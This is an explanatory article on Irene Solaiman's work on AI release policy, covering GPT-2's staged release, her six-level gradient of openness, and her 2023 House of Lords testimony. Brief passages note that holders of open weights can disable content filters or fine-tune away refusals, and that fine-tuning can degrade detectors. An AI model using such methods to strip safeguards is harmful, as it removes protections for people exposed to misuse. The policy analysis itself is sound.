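# Irene Solaiman's interviews, talks and op-eds on AI release and policy

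## Who Irene Solaiman is and how GPT-2 was released

Irene Solaiman is an American researcher in artificial intelligence and public policy. She mainly studies release, which is a developer's decision about who may use or inspect an AI system, and which parts of it. She worked at OpenAI in 2019, when the company released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's account of that process. Since 2022 she has worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download. While there, she has presented her views to audiences well outside research, including the House of Lords.

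Her training is in policy. She has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of Maryland and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. A student fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on the ethics and governance of AI, came before OpenAI, according to *Irene Solaiman*, a biography on the OECD's AI website from the time when she led OpenAI's public policy. She also started and led the company's research on bias and social impact, according to SCAI's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government website. (Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of which jobs someone held than of who led what.)

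After OpenAI, Solaiman spent a little under a year on AI policy at Zillow, the property-listings company, and in April 2022 she became head of global policy at Hugging Face. Only public listings give her title since 2025 as chief policy officer, and she still introduced herself as head of global policy in a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. She was still active at the company in March 2026, when she published its survey of open-source AI on Hugging Face.

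### Hugging Face and its stake in the argument

Hugging Face started in 2016 with a chatbot for teenagers and became a platform where developers share models and datasets. NVIDIA counts more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models there. Many of the models also run on the site, in a feature called Spaces, so visitors can try them without installing anything.

The chipmaker Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). That is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concluded in Fortune that Nvidia values Hugging Face's position at the center of open-source AI more than its business. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and not to require Nvidia hardware.

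That position is valuable only as long as developers keep publishing models that other people can download. A law restricting such publication would reduce the supply of models Hugging Face can host, and the company has lobbied against such restrictions. Its collected policy papers include a March 2024 response to a US consultation on models with widely available weights. The issue returned in July 2026, when talk of American limits on such models led Nvidia to organize an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick (2026) covers the dispute from the signers' side in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

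The same month, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about sexual deepfakes (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Her letter cited a test by the watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. Hugging Face earns revenue from hosting, so it has a financial interest in openness, and it also takes blame when an open tool does harm. This doesn't make Solaiman's arguments wrong, but she has made nearly all her public statements about release while employed there. The exception is her work on GPT-2, which she did at OpenAI while the company was holding the model back.

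### What a release hands over

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, study it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choosing.

The alternative is to keep the weights private and offer an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider can then watch for abuse, block a user or shut the service down. Outsiders see only the model's outputs, which limits how far they can check the provider's claims.

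Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open system also includes its code, training data and documentation, so that others can see what went into it and try to rebuild it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) later set out six levels between fully closed and fully open. GPT-2 ended up as an open-weight model. OpenAI published the code and eventually all the weights, but only a subset of the training text and a list of its top 1,000 sources.

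### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The results were impressive for the time but uneven. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects covered heavily in the training text, such as Brexit, but the model also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

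In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model anyway, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss publication norms.

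OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in its May update. In its first plan, it had promised only a further public discussion in six months. Now it would publish the family of models gradually, smallest first, and use each stage to see what people did with the previous release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Code for generating text, a technical paper |
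| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They are the same models.)

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models before their public release. The groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, used the models either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. They produced much of the evidence behind the later releases.

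### What the 2019 report found

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers: unskilled people motivated by a grudge or curiosity, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They then monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate organizing, where they found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no one doing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants didn't seem to understand the technology very well. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that warning the public may have drawn some potential misusers' attention to GPT-2.

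The report acknowledges that monitoring forums reveals little about the most capable malicious actors, because state-backed groups don't plan in public. The Middlebury group tested GPT-2's capability directly by fine-tuning it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and got usable synthetic propaganda for all four. By November, there was evidence that GPT-2 could help extremists, but nobody had caught them using it.

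Finding little misuse after a partial release could mean that the model is fairly harmless, that the delay worked, or that the abusers went undetected. Nine months of monitoring one model can't distinguish between these explanations, so the lack of observed misuse is a poor reason for reassurance.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested how credible people found fake news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time when the best outputs were picked by hand. The two larger versions scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article. A follow-up removed the hand-picking and scored each size out of ten. OpenAI reported 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest, and said the small difference between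 the last two made it more inclined to release the largest. Readers who noticed factual errors often excused them because the story seemed plausible, which helps explain why a more accurate model gained so little.

That reasoning is sound but limited, because it rests on comparing each model only with the one already public. The 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August, brought the larger increase, 0.65 points compared with 0.19 for the later model. If a developer checks only whether the next increase is small, a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

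GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's simplest detector, on text sampled without restrictions, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. The detector it published in November reached about 95% on the largest model, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. An adversary can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, one detector's accuracy fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms would also have to rely on other signals, such as how fast an account posts and whom it is connected to.

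Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, found that their largest model could detect GROVER's own output 92% of the time, and argued that publishing strong generators therefore helps the defense. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but answered that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable." Contrary to the GROVER result, they also found that RoBERTa, a model that classifies text and doesn't generate it, was a better detector than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. If so, defenders mostly need a generator's outputs, which OpenAI had been releasing since May, and need the weights mainly to prepare for fine-tuned versions. Even so, when OpenAI released the full weights in November, it said the purpose was to help people detect GPT-2's text.

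The report's section on bias is closest to Solaiman's own research. Probes of the two largest models found strong associations between "criminal" and men, and between "God" and Christianity. The two models showed no significant difference in bias on gender, race or religion. OpenAI put the findings and advice on use in a model card, a document published with a model to describe its uses and limits. According to the report, the probes were preliminary, and the field had no standard way to measure bias.

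### Was it a stunt?

Some researchers considered the February decision a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019. OpenAI maintained that it was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. The company had written in February that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today."

The other complaint was that withholding a model hinders research, and the critics had a point. Anyone outside the four partnerships who wanted to study the full GPT-2 had to wait or pay to train a copy. Solaiman and colleagues partly conceded this in the report, writing that private sharing shouldn't excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources and that negotiating each agreement separately didn't scale.

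The delay also did little to contain the technology. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, while two at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had already put out larger models by the time of the last release, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. Staged release had therefore more or less stopped working as a barrier before it finished. It worked better as a way to allow time for study, because the credibility surveys and the propaganda tests were done before the largest model was public. The documents don't establish whether OpenAI also enjoyed the attention.

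Some other developers took up the idea at once. In May 2019, for example, Hugging Face, Solaiman's future employer, released a chatbot demo based on GPT-2 but chose not to release the large model behind it.

### Whose idea it was

MIT Technology Review put Solaiman on its 2023 list of innovators under 35. Its profile, *Irene Solaiman* (2023), credits her with leading the new approach to GPT-2 and recommending release in phases. The published documents from 2019 show that she led the analysis of the staged release, but not that she proposed it. She is the first of fifteen authors on the report, "listed in descending order of contribution." But she is not among the seven people named on the February announcement or the eight named on the May update, where the term "staged release" first appears. She may well have pushed for phases inside the company, which the bylines wouldn't necessarily show.

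Solaiman doesn't seem to have given her own account of the release at the time. The 2019 report lists several talks and a podcast about GPT-2 by Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford, Brundage, Amanda Askell and Clark, but none by her. FWD50's *Irene Solaiman*, a conference biography from her Hugging Face years, mentions guest lectures at Harvard and technical talks at large AI labs, but includes no texts or recordings. No readable talks, panels or interviews of hers from 2019 to 2022 have been found, which leaves only her writing from those years, nearly all of it with co-authors or on behalf of an employer.

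## The 2023 Wired essay and podcast: release as a gradient

Solaiman began making her own public case about release in February 2023, ten months after she joined Hugging Face, when she posted *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She wrote the paper alone, with funding from the company. It appeared that June in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Between February and June, she presented the argument to wider audiences on podcasts and in an essay for Wired magazine.

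Solaiman argues that developers can release an AI system in many ways, although people talk as if the only options were open and closed. Each way changes who can study the system, who can abuse it and who controls it.

### The six levels

Solaiman built her scale from generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other media) that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can do |
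|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Imagen, Google's image generator | See the samples the developer picks, if they know the system exists |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Study each part as it comes out |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Type a request on a website or in a chat app and see the result |
| API | GPT-3 at its launch | Send requests from their own software; some APIs also allow fine-tuning |
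| Downloadable | OPT-175B, Meta's language model | Run, examine and alter the model, if they have the hardware |
| Fully open | BLOOM, a language model by the BigScience research community | All of that, and inspect the training data and try to rebuild the model |

At the closed end, outsiders see only the samples the developer chooses. If a company shows only animals, or people only in silhouette, nobody outside can judge how its image generator depicts different groups of people. An API reveals more, sometimes more than the provider intended. EleutherAI, an open research collective, used its testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

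People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to use it, because ordinary consumer hardware can't run the largest models. Solaiman returned to this problem in 2025 with Bommasani and other co-authors in *Beyond Release*.

Gating, or limiting access to selected people, is a separate choice in her scheme. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download. Gates on downloads are the easiest to get around, because one approved researcher can send the files to another. Stability AI had a related problem in 2022. It offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman still thinks gates are worth having because they make sharing harder, but she points out that they give a lot of power to whoever runs them.

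The second level, "staged", fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe what people can do at a given moment. GPT-2 therefore sits near the closed end, below Midjourney, even though anyone could download its smallest version on the first day. Solaiman placed systems by their original release method, and she notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today.

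### Power against misuse

Moving along the scale involves a trade-off. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, and harder for anyone to control.

She worries about closed systems mostly because of who gets to decide. Large technology companies can build powerful models because they have the data, computing power and means to sell the result. That gives them influence over how the models behave and how the public talks about them. Most of these companies are in Western countries but deploy their systems worldwide, so they can impose their cultural values on everyone else. They can also silence or dismiss their own critics, and the people most affected by AI rarely work for them.

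The risks of open release include deepfakes, disinformation and illegal imagery. Anyone who has a model's weights can disable a content filter without the developer knowing. Researchers disagree about how much the developer is to blame for such misuse. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of the people working on language processing thought professionals should bear responsibility for misuse of what they publish.

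The trade-off is less strict than a diagram suggests, because keeping the weights private doesn't make a system safe. Some attacks need only the ability to send it requests. For example, Solaiman cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training data from a language model.

Solaiman doesn't recommend a level of release. Her framework can help a developer or legislator see what a given choice gives up, but two people who accept all of it could still disagree about whether to publish a particular model. She acknowledges that nobody has settled how safe a system must be before a developer opens it to everyone. The paper is more useful for ruling out bad arguments, such as the idea that any restriction makes a system closed, than for settling hard cases.

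### What happened after GPT-2

Solaiman plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 to see which way the field was moving. Language models were mostly open until GPT-2, and limits on access became more common afterwards. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be near the open end of the gradient and larger ones, particularly from big companies, to be closed.

Across text, images and other media, the number of systems rose sharply after 2021, and so did the number of closed ones. Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, most often closed their systems completely. OpenAI more often chose a level of access between fully closed and fully open. The most open systems came mainly from smaller groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI.

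These charts show a pattern but not its cause. The largest models came from the richest companies, so the data can't show whether companies kept them private out of caution about powerful systems or for commercial reasons, and Solaiman mentions both possibilities. Her sample also isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out models that developers had fine-tuned or updated after the first release. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-2 started the trend, because models were becoming more capable and more valuable in the same years, which would have been reason enough to stop publishing them.

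Solaiman wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether open projects would push closed companies to change. At least one has changed somewhat. OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites an estimate that open models often trail closed ones by only about three months.

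On some tasks, open-weight models no longer trail closed ones. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 1678 on a test of office work, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1609. In 2023 the most powerful models were nearly all closed, but that pattern has weakened a great deal.

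### Safeguards that depend on the level

Solaiman also discusses about a dozen safeguards. Many work only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers instead of letting people download it. These include limiting how many requests each user makes, requiring accounts, logging what people type and writing fixed answers to dangerous questions.

In principle, a license still applies to anyone who downloads the model. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came with a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. But the owner has to find violators and pay to pursue them, and it can't see what people do on their own machines.

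The safeguards that still work further along the scale include retraining, which changes the model's weights, and documentation such as model cards. Solaiman is careful not to oversell any safeguard. Filters, for example, involve a moral judgment about what to block. Stable Diffusion's filter mostly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through. A filter on sensitive topics can also block whole identity groups.

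Public scrutiny is also a safeguard. When Meta released a demo of its Galactica language model, people pointed out risks such as disinformation, and the company withdrew it within three days. Solaiman uses the case to argue for interfaces that people without programming skills can use. The case also suggests that fairly limited access can expose some serious flaws, since the public needed only a demo.

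These safeguards leave developers judging their own releases, so Solaiman asks for a third-party body to convene discussion and for public money to help smaller research groups afford computing power. She also distinguishes "responsible" from "safe". A responsible release could mean one that meets every enforceable safeguard. A regulator could check that, even though nobody can certify a general-purpose model as harmless.

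### From the paper to Wired and the podcasts

Her Wired essay, *Generative AI Systems Aren't Just Open or Closed Source*, carried the scale to general readers. Frank Gilbane recommended it in Gilbane Advisor, his newsletter for people who work in content technology, as a four-minute summary of the paper. By his description it kept the six levels and the focus on policy and on responsible, ethical release. The line introducing it read in part: "It's more responsible to envision releases along a gradient." (Magazine editors often write such lines, so the wording may not be hers.)

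The essay is a four-minute read of roughly a thousand words, so it could have included the release charts and the catalog of safeguards only in outline, if at all. It did present release as a scale, which Gilbane considered a useful foundation for thinking about the subject. MIT Technology Review's award profile of Solaiman the same year simplified the argument further, saying that more openness helps both auditors and bad actors, while more closed systems may concentrate power but limit harm. That is a fair account of her trade-off, but someone who read only this version could again think of release as a choice between two opposite camps.

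Solaiman spoke at greater length on The Gradient Podcast, in a 72-minute interview with Daniel Bashir that was recorded on March 14, about a month after the paper, and released in April 2023. Going by the timed list of topics, they spent around 19 minutes on release, including GPT-2, the views of open-source advocates and the practical difficulty of keeping models closed. They spent about three minutes on race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster. A shorter segment covered the limits of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and the question of who counts as a researcher.

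The episode has no published transcript, and its list of topics is poor evidence of what Solaiman argued. However, one entry mentions her "concerns about marketing 'de-biasing' and oversimplification" in connection with a paper by the AI company Anthropic on whether models can correct their own moral errors. The entry doesn't give her reasons, but she had written in her own paper that no system can be fully safe or unbiased for all groups of people, which would be a reason to distrust a product advertised as "de-biased."

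She also discussed release strategies with Justin Hendrix in the first half of *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press podcast episode dated May 28, 2023.

### Is one scale enough?

If one developer publishes a model's weights but says nothing about the training data, and another publishes the data but keeps the weights behind an API, Solaiman's scale puts the first model closer to the open end. Someone worried about the data would prefer the second. That concern has a basis, since a Stanford investigation in 2023 found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset.

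Nobel and colleagues, two law professors and an electrical engineer, build their account of openness around this problem. They divide an AI system into eight components:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts (standing instructions that a provider gives the model)
- operational records and controls
- applications
- human labor

Each has its own spectrum of openness, and opening one can serve a goal such as safety while opening another undermines it.

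They mainly criticize the open-or-closed binary, which Solaiman had criticized three years earlier, and they cite her paper to support the idea that components vary separately. She had already sorted what a developer can release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the material needed to analyze its risks, and the material needed to replicate it. Her six levels mostly describe access to the model itself. She says explicitly that hosted and API access cover only the model, and that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance" of the many components in a release. The objection therefore applies more to the scale on its own, which is how most people encountered it, than to the paper.

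The scale also doesn't measure legal permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), it requires developers to make the code, the parameters and information about the data available, and to let people use the system for any purpose. BLOOM is at the fully open end of Solaiman's scale but wouldn't meet this definition, because its license forbids some uses. A model whose developer described the training data in detail without publishing it might meet the definition, but Solaiman would class that model as only downloadable.

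A framework with more dimensions is too complicated to explain in a four-minute essay. Eight components would have 256 possible combinations even if each could only be open or closed, and each has more than two settings. A single scale with six levels is a reasonable first correction for readers who think of release as either open or closed, but it is a poor basis for a statute, which has to specify what a developer must disclose or may withhold.

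Policymakers have been slow to adopt even the simple version of this idea. Nobel and colleagues complain that the US government's main report on open models, from 2024, dealt almost entirely with weights, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. They think treating release as either open or closed is harmful because it makes an outright ban look like a normal policy option. Their example is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required safety certifications that developers of powerful open-weight models couldn't provide, because they can't monitor or update copies they no longer control.

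Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) pose a more serious challenge to Solaiman in *Open (For Business)*. They accept her gradient, then ask what people gain from the most open systems. They find real benefits, since outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on these systems. But training a large model from scratch, or running one for many users, takes computing power that few organizations besides big technology companies have. Even non-corporate projects usually rent it from those companies. Widder and colleagues conclude in the Nature version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in AI, and that talk of openness often makes it worse.

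If they are right, the trade-off looks less balanced, because a developer that publishes its weights takes on the full risk of misuse but does little to spread power. Solaiman recognized part of this problem when she wrote that even when large companies open-source a system, the people who contribute to it are working toward the company's interests. She called for public funding for computing to try to remedy this. Still, she presents avoiding concentrated power as one of the most prominent reasons to grant access at all, and Widder and colleagues give good grounds for giving that reason less weight. The case for openness then depends more on outside research and auditing, where they largely agree with her.

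The planned sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia is an awkward new example for their argument. Nvidia would own a leading library of downloadable models and also sell the chips needed to run them.

### Gemini 4 Carbon on the scale

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in 2026 is a good test of the scheme. The model is strong at software engineering and cybersecurity, including finding flaws that attackers could use. On October 28, when only selected users had access, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, reported that Google planned to start with some cyber defenders and then add partners through its Fairwind Program. The company would use their feedback to refine its safeguards. Flynn (2026) had introduced the program in September, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, as a way to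 give limited access to governments and trusted partners. On November 10, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

In Solaiman's vocabulary, this was a staged release of a gated model that stayed on Google's computers throughout. In October the model did not fit at any one point on the single scale, but her separate treatment of gating describes it well. Google also published test results, including a 54.8% score on judging whether software flaws can be exploited, while keeping the weights private. That combination is easier to describe component by component.

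Google's staged release has an advantage over GPT-2's because Google can still cut off anyone's access. It gradually opened a single model to more people, while OpenAI released successively larger models that it could not take back.

It also moved much faster, going from selected users to the general public in 13 days. Solaiman wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. By her standard, two weeks is too short to learn much about how a model affects its users, though it may be enough for security teams to patch some urgent flaws and report a weak filter.

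## Evidence to the House of Lords in 2023: testing and disclosure

On November 8, 2023, Solaiman took questions from the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee was studying large language models and wanted to know whether safety rules would hold back open developers and entrench the biggest companies. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) is a full transcript of the session.

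Solaiman joined from California, where it was not yet half past six in the morning. The other witnesses were Moez Draief, who ran the AI company Mozilla.ai, John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, and Adriano Koshiyama, who co-led the AI auditing firm Holistic AI. (The transcript describes Solaiman as "formerly of DeepMind". This is probably a clerical error, since her biographies say OpenAI. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the web page for the inquiry, gives only her Hugging Face job.)

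### Disclosure matters more than the label

Baroness Fraser asked how open a model has to be before it counts as open source. Draief wouldn't name a minimum, and Solaiman said that "there is no specific definition for open source regarding language models." That was fair at the time, because the Open Source Initiative didn't publish its AI definition until the following October. Hugging Face had also preferred the broader term "open models" in its *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, sent in September.

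She cared most about disclosure. She said that developers have almost full control over how they release a model and don't often publish how they decided. Outsiders can see that a model came out behind an API, for example, but not which risks the developer considered first or which ones it accepted. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 was an exception. Her own example was BLOOM, whose makers documented the whole process, but she added that no standard existed for such documentation.

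She also told the committee that Hugging Face was "very transparent". Later evidence is mixed at best. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how much detail developers gave about social impacts when they released models, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Hugging Face averaged 0.43, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI, 0.86 for BigScience (which made BLOOM) and 1.30 for Google. Solaiman advised on the study, so she is very unlikely to have been protecting her employer. A company can publish its code and data and still score badly on this measure, but social impact is the area she told the committee she worked on.

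### Testing before and after release

Lord Hall asked whether safety tests before release should be mandatory for some models, and if so, which ones. Solaiman said that risk assessments before deployment are necessary, but that some risks, such as effects on jobs, can't be assessed until people are using the system. A developer can test in advance whether a model drafts a decent contract, but whether law firms will hire fewer junior lawyers as a result depends on what the firms and their clients do over several years. She therefore wanted repeated assessments after deployment as well.

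McDermid agreed that testing before deployment was "necessary but far from sufficient." He said a model that gives good advice on treating sepsis in adults could give bad advice on a children's ward. Later in the session he added a condition that Solaiman's answer lacked. A regulator can let people use a system and judge it afterwards if the harm is easy to spot and put right, perhaps by paying compensation, but approval has to come first if the harm is a plane crash.

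His condition poses a problem for open models. Assessment after deployment is most useful when the developer can act on the findings, but once the weights are public, the developer can only release a better version and hope that people switch. The case for thorough testing before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, at least where the possible harm is serious. Solaiman didn't draw this conclusion or offer the criteria that Lord Hall had asked for. Draief gave the main reason to be careful with mandatory tests, which is that expensive ones would favor the few developers able to pay for them.

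### What WinoBias can and can't show

Solaiman used WinoBias, a test of gender bias, to explain how little a single evaluation reveals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, and a system has to work out which person a pronoun refers to. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) quotes one pair of sentences, "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she" in place of "he".

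The overwhelmed person is the physician in both sentences, since being overwhelmed is a reason to hire help. The pronoun's gender is no clue. But in the US labor statistics behind the test, 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women, so the "he" sentence fits the stereotype and the "she" sentence goes against it. A system that gets only the "he" sentence right is probably relying on the stereotype. To pass, a system must be equally accurate on both kinds of sentence. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 scored an average of 21.1 points out of 100 lower for accuracy on the sentences that went against the stereotype.

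Newer models had the same problem. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-3.5 got 34% of the anti-stereotype questions wrong and 12% of the others. GPT-4 got 26% and 8% wrong. The gap shrank from 22 points to 18, but the ratio between the two error rates grew from 2.8 to 3.2, so even on this narrow test it is debatable whether GPT-4 was less biased. Both models had also very likely seen the test sentences in training, because the test is public.

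Solaiman objected that WinoBias turns gender into a number and treats it as binary. It also doesn't measure bias about race or age, or bias in what a model writes when asked for a job reference. Hugging Face similarly said in its written evidence that developers have more tests for gender than for age, religion or disability. Zhao and colleagues themselves warned that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. They also retrained one system, partly on text with the genders swapped, and cut its gap on the harder sentences from 26.6 points to 1.1. That was a real improvement, but it also means that a developer can train for the test.

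Solaiman concluded that the best assessment happens in context, with tests made for a particular use. This seems right, but a test made for a recruitment tool can't be used to compare it with a tutoring app, as a crude test that everyone runs could. When Koshiyama suggested testing for "toxicity", by which he meant foul or abusive language, she objected that the term was "very fuzzy" and asked for more specificity. She was right about the term, but she didn't name a test she would require instead.

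### Who should do the testing

Lord Hall then asked who should set the criteria. Solaiman said that no organization, however large, has all the expertise it needs to analyze a system. She pointed to Defcon, a hacker conference, where community college students had learned red-teaming that August. She also wanted governments to build their own expertise in each area of risk, with help from third-party auditors.

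She was right about government capacity. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to ten British regulators and published the results in its inquiry report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased systems, had no specialists in AI governance, and the medicines regulator had one and a half. Several regulators also lacked the expertise to carry out technical audits.

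Koshiyama had done such audits and found open models much easier to work with. To audit a closed model, he had to negotiate with the company's IT department and its developers, but he could test an open one without those negotiations, as long as he knew what the client wanted to use it for. He sells audits, so he has a stake in whether they are needed, but he has no obvious reason to favor open models. His testimony was probably the best practical support for openness that the committee heard that day.

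### Openness, access and self-interest

Baroness Harding asked whether the arguments on both sides were just commercial self-interest. Solaiman replied that she was speaking from industry herself, and that regulators should always treat what industry tells them with some scepticism. She added that at academic and digital rights conferences she was hearing "frankly, fear" that researchers outside the companies couldn't study the social effects of language models, even through simple APIs.

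This led her to distinguish openness, which here meant what a developer publishes, from access, which meant what a researcher can do with it. A large model may be open, but a university group without the computing power to run it has no real access. An API doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because someone who wants to make a model less biased may need to do more than send it questions.

Her advice about scepticism applies here too, because wider access for researchers benefits a company that hosts models as well as research. The company's interest is clearer in the written evidence, in which it asked the government to protect open source where that served accountability, and to consult open-source developers when designing exemptions from the rules. Solaiman didn't ask for exemptions in person.

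Koshiyama told the committee that facial recognition models had been free to download for years, and that academics had repeatedly shown they were biased by race, gender and age. He said nobody had fixed them and businesses were still using them. Draief had argued earlier that openness lets many people find problems and supply fixes. In this case people only found the problems, perhaps because no one was responsible for fixing them. Koshiyama also passed on a client's argument for closed software, which was that a vendor can hire an outside tester and accept liability if something goes wrong.

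McDermid doubted that open weights would help a regulator much, saying he would learn nothing from looking at two billion numbers. He would rather know whether the training data resembled the people the system would be used on, since a mismatch makes bias likely. A developer could supply that information without releasing the weights. Researchers can learn more from weights than he suggested, because they can also run and alter the model. But for regulators, his point supports Solaiman's emphasis on disclosure more than it supports publishing weights.

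### When other people alter an open model

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how anyone can test a model before deployment if its developer publishes it and other people then fine-tune it. She added that a witness the day before had complained that correcting a new version does nothing about the old ones.

Solaiman said that Hugging Face could take some weights down from its platform, so a model's availability can change. Removing weights stops new downloads from the most convenient source, and the company can also remove altered versions posted there. But it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. Removal also depends on the company noticing the problem, and the "undressing" tools that AI Forensics found among Hugging Face's highly ranked Spaces in 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

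In the other part of her answer, she described model cards as a community norm, not a legal requirement, and said that "all models on our platform" came with one, generally including a set of evaluations. The claim that all models had cards was wrong. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards for only 32,111. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), from the month after she testified, found that 60% of 55,280 models had no card.

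Her claim that almost all popular models have a model card is better supported, since the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But only 15.4% of the cards had a section on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 47% had one. Two of Liang's co-authors on the count were Hugging Face employees. Results from later samples vary a good deal. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found no information about evaluation in about 74% of the cards it covered. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% of 100 cards included performance measures, but few described safety tests, bias or limitations in any depth.

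Even a perfect card describes only the model its developer tested. If someone fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, the original card is out of date for that version, and it has no effect on the copies. A careful user can learn from the card what to test again, which is useful but isn't what Baroness Stowell asked about.

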